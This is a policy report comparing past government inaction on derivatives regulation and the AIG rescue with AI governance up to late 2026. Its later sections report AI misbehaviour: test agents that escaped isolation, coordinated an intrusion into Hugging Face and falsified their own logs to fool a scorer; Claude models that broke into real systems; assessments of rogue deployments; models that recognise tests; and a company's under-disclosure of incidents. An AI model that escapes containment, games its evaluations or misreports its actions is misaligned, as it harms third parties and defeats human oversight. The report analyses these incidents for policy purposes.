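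The Working Group also found "no compelling evidence of problems" with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the futures law. It reached this view only a year after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management. But it repeated an earlier recommendation that regulators get better information about the risks in some dealers' unregulated affiliates. Greenspan declined to endorse this recommendation, though he deferred to the agencies responsible.

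### The growth of the market and the rescue of AIG

The Bank for International Settlements, which collects figures from dealers, put the notional value of over-the-counter derivatives at about $95 trillion at the end of 2000. It peaked at $672.6 trillion in June 2008, when the contracts' market value was about $20 trillion, or 3 percent of the notional amount.

Credit default swaps grew even faster, from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion three years later. They deserve more attention than their share of the total suggests, because the notional amount of a credit default swap is roughly the most its seller could have to pay. The Working Group's 1999 breakdown of the market by type gave no figure for credit derivatives. The 2000 Act thus deregulated a product that was still too small for anyone to know much about its effects.

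AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, and its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold protection on more than $500 billion of assets, including $79 billion of risky mortgage securities. The company did not expect to pay out on the mortgage contracts, so it did not set money aside or buy protection of its own. But the contracts required collateral if the securities lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion in collateral in July 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011).

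In September 2008 rating agencies downgraded AIG, and its trading partners demanded another $14 billion to $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The public commitment eventually reached $182.3 billion, a total that GAO (2011) also gives, and AIG used at most $141.8 billion of it at any one time. The government got back about $23 billion more than it paid out, but this simple cash profit leaves out other economic costs, such as the risk taxpayers took during a panic.

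Derivatives were only part of AIG's trouble. Its life insurance companies also lent bonds to banks in exchange for cash, and AIG invested much of the cash in mortgage securities. When the banks returned the bonds and wanted their money, AIG could not sell the securities for what it had paid. By the day of the rescue, the swaps and the bond lending had lost similar amounts, about $50 billion in total. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, therefore argues that the usual story blames derivatives too much.

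Both businesses already had regulators. State insurance departments oversaw the companies that owned the bonds, and a small federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw the parent company and its derivatives unit. A former director of that office compared its supervision of such firms to "a gnat on an elephant". This undermines the Working Group's confidence in existing supervisors, but also makes it less certain that the CFTC would have done better.

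### How much derivatives contributed to the crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009. Six of its ten members supported the final report, three Republican appointees wrote a joint dissent, and a fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own (R Street Institute, 2016). Born was one of the six, so she was judging a decision she had opposed.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It held that derivatives had done damage in three ways. Investors bought more of the risky mortgage securities because they could buy protection against losses on them. Banks created "synthetic" securities, which held no mortgages and paid out according to how other mortgage securities performed, so several investors could lose money on the same bad loans. And when the losses came, panic spread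 because nobody knew which firms would have to pay.

In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the other three Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, put more weight on a worldwide surplus of cheap credit, bad mortgages and reckless management. They pointed out that Britain and Spain had housing bubbles despite very different mortgage systems, and that banks failed in European countries with stricter rules than America's. They also observed that for every investor who loses on a synthetic security, another gains.

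The European comparison seriously weakens the claim that one American law was the main cause of the crisis. The zero-sum argument is weaker, because a hedge fund's winnings do not replace the capital of a bank that lost the bet, and the dissenters themselves say that some investors used these securities to enlarge their bets on housing. They also agree with the majority about much of what happened at AIG. They attribute its failure partly to ineffective regulation, and explain that officials rescued it because it had sold so many credit default swaps to other large firms.

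Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, disagreed with both groups. He mainly blamed government housing policy, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, and wanted the government to withdraw from the mortgage market instead of adding financial rules. The majority replied that loans backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had performed much better than others. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2 percent of those loans were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of loans in private mortgage securities.

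The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes most of the crisis losses to ordinary borrowing and mortgage investments, and this is probably right. Interest rate and currency swaps made up most of the derivatives market and did little harm, and regulating swaps would not have stopped lenders from giving mortgages to people who could not repay them. But credit derivatives made some of the losses larger and harder to trace, and made it dangerous to let AIG fail.

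The majority considered the Federal Reserve's inaction on mortgages more important. The Fed had been able to set standards for mortgages from all lenders since 1994, but it did not use that power effectively despite repeated warnings. Its general counsel later explained that officials had expected the market to police itself unless someone had already identified a problem.

### Waiting without information or authority

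The Working Group had promised in 1999 to keep monitoring the market and to consider new rules if problems arose, but the government had not arranged to collect evidence of problems or to act on it.

No law required traders to report their swaps to a public agency. Surveys of dealers showed the size of the market but not which firms would owe money to which others if house prices fell. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to work out the exposures from Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

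The years before the crisis also gave regulators little evidence about the risk. AIG could lose large sums on its mortgage swaps only if house prices fell in many places at once, which did not happen until 2007. Until then AIG collected fees, and each quiet year looked like more evidence that the contracts were safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology looks safer the longer it goes without a disaster. That reasoning works only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused trouble by then.

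Regulators did fix one problem they could see. By 2005 dealers had huge backlogs of credit default swaps that they had agreed by phone but not confirmed in writing. The New York Fed called in the main firms, which cut the backlog and later set up a central record of trades. The IMF thinks these improvements probably helped the market run more smoothly during the crisis. The dealers cooperated because each needed to know what it was owed, but they had no similar reason to limit risks that would fall on the rest of the economy.

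The 2000 Act also made it hard to respond to bad news. In September 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, called credit default swaps a "regulatory black hole" and asked Congress to act immediately. AIG had decided in early 2006 to stop selling protection on the riskiest mortgages, but the contracts it had already sold ran for years. Born had promised that any rule would apply only to new contracts, so a rule adopted after AIG's decision would have come too late for the company. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the lock-in share rose before anyone heard the alarm, and an agency without the power to act could not have used even a timely warning.

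The Working Group did name one condition that might justify new rules. It said that electronic trading systems for swaps might need some regulation if other markets came to rely on their prices. That could have served as a rough trigger for regulation, but it was unrelated to whether the seller of a swap could pay.

Congress reversed course in July 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act. Its section on derivatives requires firms to report swaps to data repositories and to put many standard ones through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both as prices move. Large dealers must register and meet capital requirements. Firms first had to clear some swaps in March 2013, almost fifteen years after Born's request for comment. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing house, as the Working Group had warned when it recommended regulating such systems.

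The derivatives business survived the new rules. The world market was about $700 trillion in notional value in 2024, slightly above its 2008 peak. But some European dealers avoided trading with American firms to stay outside the rules, so the fear of losing business abroad had some basis.

Full regulation in 1998 would have been risky, because the CFTC was a small agency with disputed jurisdiction and credit default swaps were still rare. A duty to report trades would have been far less burdensome and easy to repeal if it proved useless. The reports could have shown that AIG was selling protection on mortgages and buying almost none. But they would have helped only if someone read them and had the authority to demand collateral.

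## What has happened while governments held back on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. No large company paused, and no government forced one to.

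This may not have been inaction in McConnell and 't Hart's sense, which applies only when intervention was plausible. In 2023 no government could have checked whether companies abroad had stopped training. Some governments took smaller steps. A week after the letter, Britain published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, without a new law, while officials monitored the results. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests of the largest new models to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

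### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

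Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, arguing that a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one used for trivial tasks. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach.

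Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on their report. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. The veto is the best example in the AI record of waiting that led to action, because Newsom gave reasons, considered new evidence and then acted, though he did not name a trigger. The delay probably did little harm, since no AI disaster on the scale that SB 1047 addressed happened in the meantime.

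### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but the bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to it.

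In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome, and the order called for a draft federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws. Despite the order, New York's governor signed a law similar to SB 53 later that month.

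The December pre-emption order tried to stop states from experimenting with AI laws, which makes it an odd kind of inaction. A government that only wanted to wait could have let the states experiment and learned from the results with little effort.

### The voluntary framework and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The law firm Paul, Weiss says the federal government took a "totally hands-off approach" to AI for more than a year before June 2026. That policy changed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The National Security Agency would use classified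 tests to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited the order as proof that the administration still had little desire to regulate. That was a fair reading of the text, but on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July.

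Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release in July.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that after what happened to Anthropic no company can safely treat a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American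 Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

Just Security had pointed out that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one without it. This is a good argument about formal licences, but OpenAI complied without a formal order, so a court had no order to block. Conner is therefore right that the government controlled these releases. "Licensing" may still be too generous a word, because an applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal. The administration finished its framework in August but had not published it when Conner wrote in October.

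The classified tests in effect trigger extra scrutiny for any model that passes a set threshold, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

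### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, after AI companies publicly warned about the dangers of their most advanced models, reporters asked leading federal politicians what they would do. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) records their answers.

- Trump called the issue a "hoax". He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.
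- Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China.
- John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get any traction.
- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. She opposed pre-empting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

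The House and Senate had dozens of AI bills before them, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress may extend that term, as it did with the temporary ban on internet access taxes. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Other bills would make the Energy Department test advanced models or would require a "kill switch".

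None of these bills had enough support to pass. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Senator John Kennedy, who sponsored one of the kill-switch bills, said that a broader AI law was certainly impossible before the November elections and probably impossible in the weeks after them. On 19 November three members of the House published only an outline of a law, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). By early December Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the election results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

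### Delays in Europe and Britain

The European Union did pass a general law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due a year later, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay.

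Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. By mid-2025, ministers had delayed the bill until at least 2026, reportedly in part to avoid a dispute with the Trump administration.

The table sorts these decisions by McConnell and 't Hart's types. Several have more than one cause, so some labels are debatable.

| Decision | Effect | Type of inaction |
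|---|---|---|
| Response to the pause letter, 2023 | No government imposed a pause | Calculated in Britain; elsewhere few governments gave reasons |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | California waited a year for advice | Calculated |
| Senate vote on the moratorium, 2025 | States stayed free to legislate | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | California regulated the largest developers | None |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Federal officials tried to stop states from acting | Ideological |
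| Order on voluntary access, June 2026 | The government asked to see models but required nothing | Partly ideological |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Two models left the market for over two weeks | None |
| Congress, 2026 | No general law | Imposed by disagreement; ideological for Trump and Johnson |
| EU postponement | Duties for high-risk uses start later | Reluctant, with pressure from industry |
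| Britain's delayed bill | No binding rules for the most powerful models | Calculated, but for diplomatic reasons |

Some calculated delays, such as Newsom's veto, fit the economic case for waiting. Britain's postponement of its bill fits poorly, because the government was waiting to please an ally rather than to get more evidence.

### GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written propaganda

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been less certain, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it was not sure the decision was right. It gave no date or probability for the misuse it feared.

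OpenAI released larger versions in stages and watched for abuse. In August two graduate students from Brown University trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it. OpenAI published the original in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The likely reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth the trouble. Its text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and people who wanted to spread lies could write them by hand. The delay does not explain the lack of misuse, because no wave of propaganda followed even though anyone could have used the students' copy from August and the full model was freely available from November.

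The kinds of misuse OpenAI had listed did appear once models improved. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 unreliable sites written mostly by AI in the spring of 2023 and 1,271 two years later. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped more than 20 deceptive or hostile operations that tried to use its models that year, though few attracted much of an audience. OpenAI was right in 2019 about how people would misuse such models, but it expected the misuse several years too early. A government lost nothing by ignoring the warning that year, but it would have been badly prepared for 2023 if it had concluded from GPT-2 that the danger was imaginary.

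### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) could disrupt that year's elections, in which billions of people could vote.

Several groups then counted how AI had been used in elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a database of election deepfakes kept by the magazine *Wired*. In 39 of them, nobody meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a real video or hiring an impersonator. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 AI-made fakes that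 went viral during Britain's general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 false claims about the US election, of which about 6 percent involved generative AI.

These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. They would probably omit a cloned voice in a private message, and they do not measure whether voters came to distrust genuine recordings. But the forecast of widespread disruption was wrong for 2024, because a fake that swung a national election would have had to reach many people, and researchers would probably have found it.

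Prevention may partly explain the low count. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. About twenty states had laws on election deepfakes by November. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone ChatGPT turned away could use a free image generator without such limits. A bigger reason for the low count is therefore probably the one Kapoor and Narayanan gave, that liars already had cheap tools that worked.

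The worst harm from deepfakes came from sexual material, while the harm to elections, where public debate had concentrated, turned out to be small. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint.

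### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI safety researchers have warned for years that a system trained to score well on a test may find ways to cheat. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little human direction). Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet, but some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

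Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the episode for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they still joined in.

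The direct damage was limited. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on the other models and datasets it hosts for customers. Some agents also worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the logs that the investigators evaluated contained at least one false entry. The falsifications were small and were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. They are still the most important finding for a policy of waiting, because a government that waits for evidence of dangerous behaviour will often depend on logs like these.

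The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand complete logs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One investigator, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, wrote that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

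### The response to the attack

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It later published its own report, tightened the isolation of its tests and added monitoring. METR called for routine independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these investigations should establish, including whether a particular round of training had encouraged the behaviour. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and that companies should be required to report serious incidents.

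California already had a reporting law, SB 53, but it fits this kind of incident badly. It requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. Deceptive behaviour by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a broader clause, which covered models that act on their own in ways no user requested, if this increased the risk of a serious disaster. By waiting, the state got a law that companies disliked less, but it went without a reporting rule that would probably have suited the July attack better.

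State attorneys general relied mostly on older law. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit uses the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and its public nuisance law, which is normally used for matters such as pollution. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

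Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding how often such incidents happen. According to the complaint, the company told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

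The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. A judge could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests models. If the court grants those requests, a judge will in effect write safety rules for OpenAI because no legislature has written suitable rules for all AI companies.

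### Why the record is a weak test of waiting

Unlike the year 2000 problem, AI offers no natural experiment, because the leading companies sell much the same models everywhere. A customer in Texas uses a model whose developer has published a safety plan because California requires one, and has documented the model's training because the EU requires it. If that customer comes to no harm, the reason could be federal restraint, California's law, the company's own testing or luck.

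The absence of a catastrophe since the pause letter is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Suppose an official thought in 2023 that there was a 30 percent chance that AI was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe eventually. If a technology that dangerous had only a 10 percent chance of causing one within three years, three years without one should lower the official's estimate to about 28 percent. Most people who worry about such a catastrophe expect it from systems more capable than those of 2023, so for them the early years are even weaker evidence.

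The record is more informative about how quickly governments respond to a warning. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models about two months after the company announced what Mythos could do. California took a year to replace a vetoed bill, and four months to sue after the break-in at Hugging Face. Congress received its first prominent request for a moratorium in March 2023 and has still not passed a general AI law. For anything that needs a federal statute, the chance of a timely response (q in the earlier worked example) has so far been low.

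It also depends on what governments are told. If California's figures are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

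## Could the risks of transformative AI shrink without government action?

Cars ended the manure problem by replacing horses, but nothing safer is about to replace AI. The risks of AI could still shrink without government action in other ways. AI could improve or spread too slowly to do sudden damage. Models could turn out to be easy to align, meaning that training reliably makes them do what their developers and users intend. Defenders could gain more from AI than attackers. Or companies could hold back for their own reasons. A government that waits is relying on at least one of these, so it needs to know how soon it would notice if none of them were happening.

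### Slow progress and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will arrive slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still consider AI important. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades because it requires organisations to change how they work. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole buildings around electric power.

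Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because bad experiences and regulation make people careful. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models, but they still want governments to act by collecting evidence and making society more resilient.

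The economic statistics still fit their account. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1 percent in a year, near the bottom of the recent range for annual growth.

The models themselves are improving much faster than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It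 guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

However, the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the work properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

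Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers, working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task.

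METR's report was their largest piece of evidence. They infer from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If AI accounts for four fifths of a doubling in multiplicative terms, its contribution is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4 percent. But METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4. At the bottom of that range, the forecast would lose much of its support.

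The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. Between those two estimates, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts this unstable need wide margins of error, but most recent mistakes have been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public, AI experts and especially superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) had expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

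AI can progress quickly even if adoption is slow. Slow adoption gives schools, courts and employers time to adapt, but it does little about dangers that start inside AI companies, which use their newest models before anyone else can buy them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not protect it well against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

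Slowness would therefore make waiting safe only if progress levelled off before AI could do most of its own research, or if AI research ran into bottlenecks as hard to remove as those in a hospital. Governments should find out fairly soon. The slowest of the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations points to mid-2028, so if companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year, the November forecasts were too early. If the forecasts are right, a government that counted on slowness will discover its mistake when it has the least time to respond. If progress doubles in speed, a bill that takes 18 months to pass will have to deal with models that would have been three years away at the old pace.

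### Is alignment turning out to be easy?

Companies have a good commercial reason to align their models, since customers don't want to pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues in unusual detail that this work is succeeding well enough for now. It argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the faults it knows about should do little harm. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop some of the harm if these judgements are wrong. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)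 points out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but they say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

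If the risk is low because AI capabilities are limited, it will stay low only while they remain limited. Aligned models would remain safe as they became more capable, but nobody has shown that current models are aligned well enough to do so.

The behaviour of AI models in tests is not encouraging. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In those cases,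 the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

The misconfiguration is a partial excuse, because a model's attack on a real company that it mistook for a fictional one is different from an attack intended to do harm. But Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, attributing the incidents to the configuration rather than to misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the company, includes the episode among a critic's complaints.

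Researchers also disagree about how aligned current models are in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, especially on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. In the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong, an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood more than to its claims.

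Commercial pressure should eventually fix sloppiness that customers notice. It is less likely to fix a fault that makes a model look better than it is, or one that appears only when the model detects no sign of being checked. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model trustworthy or only taught it to pass. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

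Easy alignment would remove the need for government action only if today's methods kept working on much stronger models and every leading developer applied them, including the less careful ones. A government could not count on finding out quickly if this were false. One of the four Claude break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests and missed the relevant set. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. These searches were for break-ins, which leave traces such as web addresses. A model that quietly did poor safety research would leave fewer traces and might look safe for years, as AIG's mortgage swaps did.

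Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which is close to what this report calls a trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but a trigger restrains a company less when the company can change it.

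### HAWK and the balance between attack and defence

An AI model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Defenders can search their own software before releasing it and fix a flaw for every user at once, which gives them a large advantage. If they keep getting the best models first, they could find most of the serious flaws before attackers do.

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

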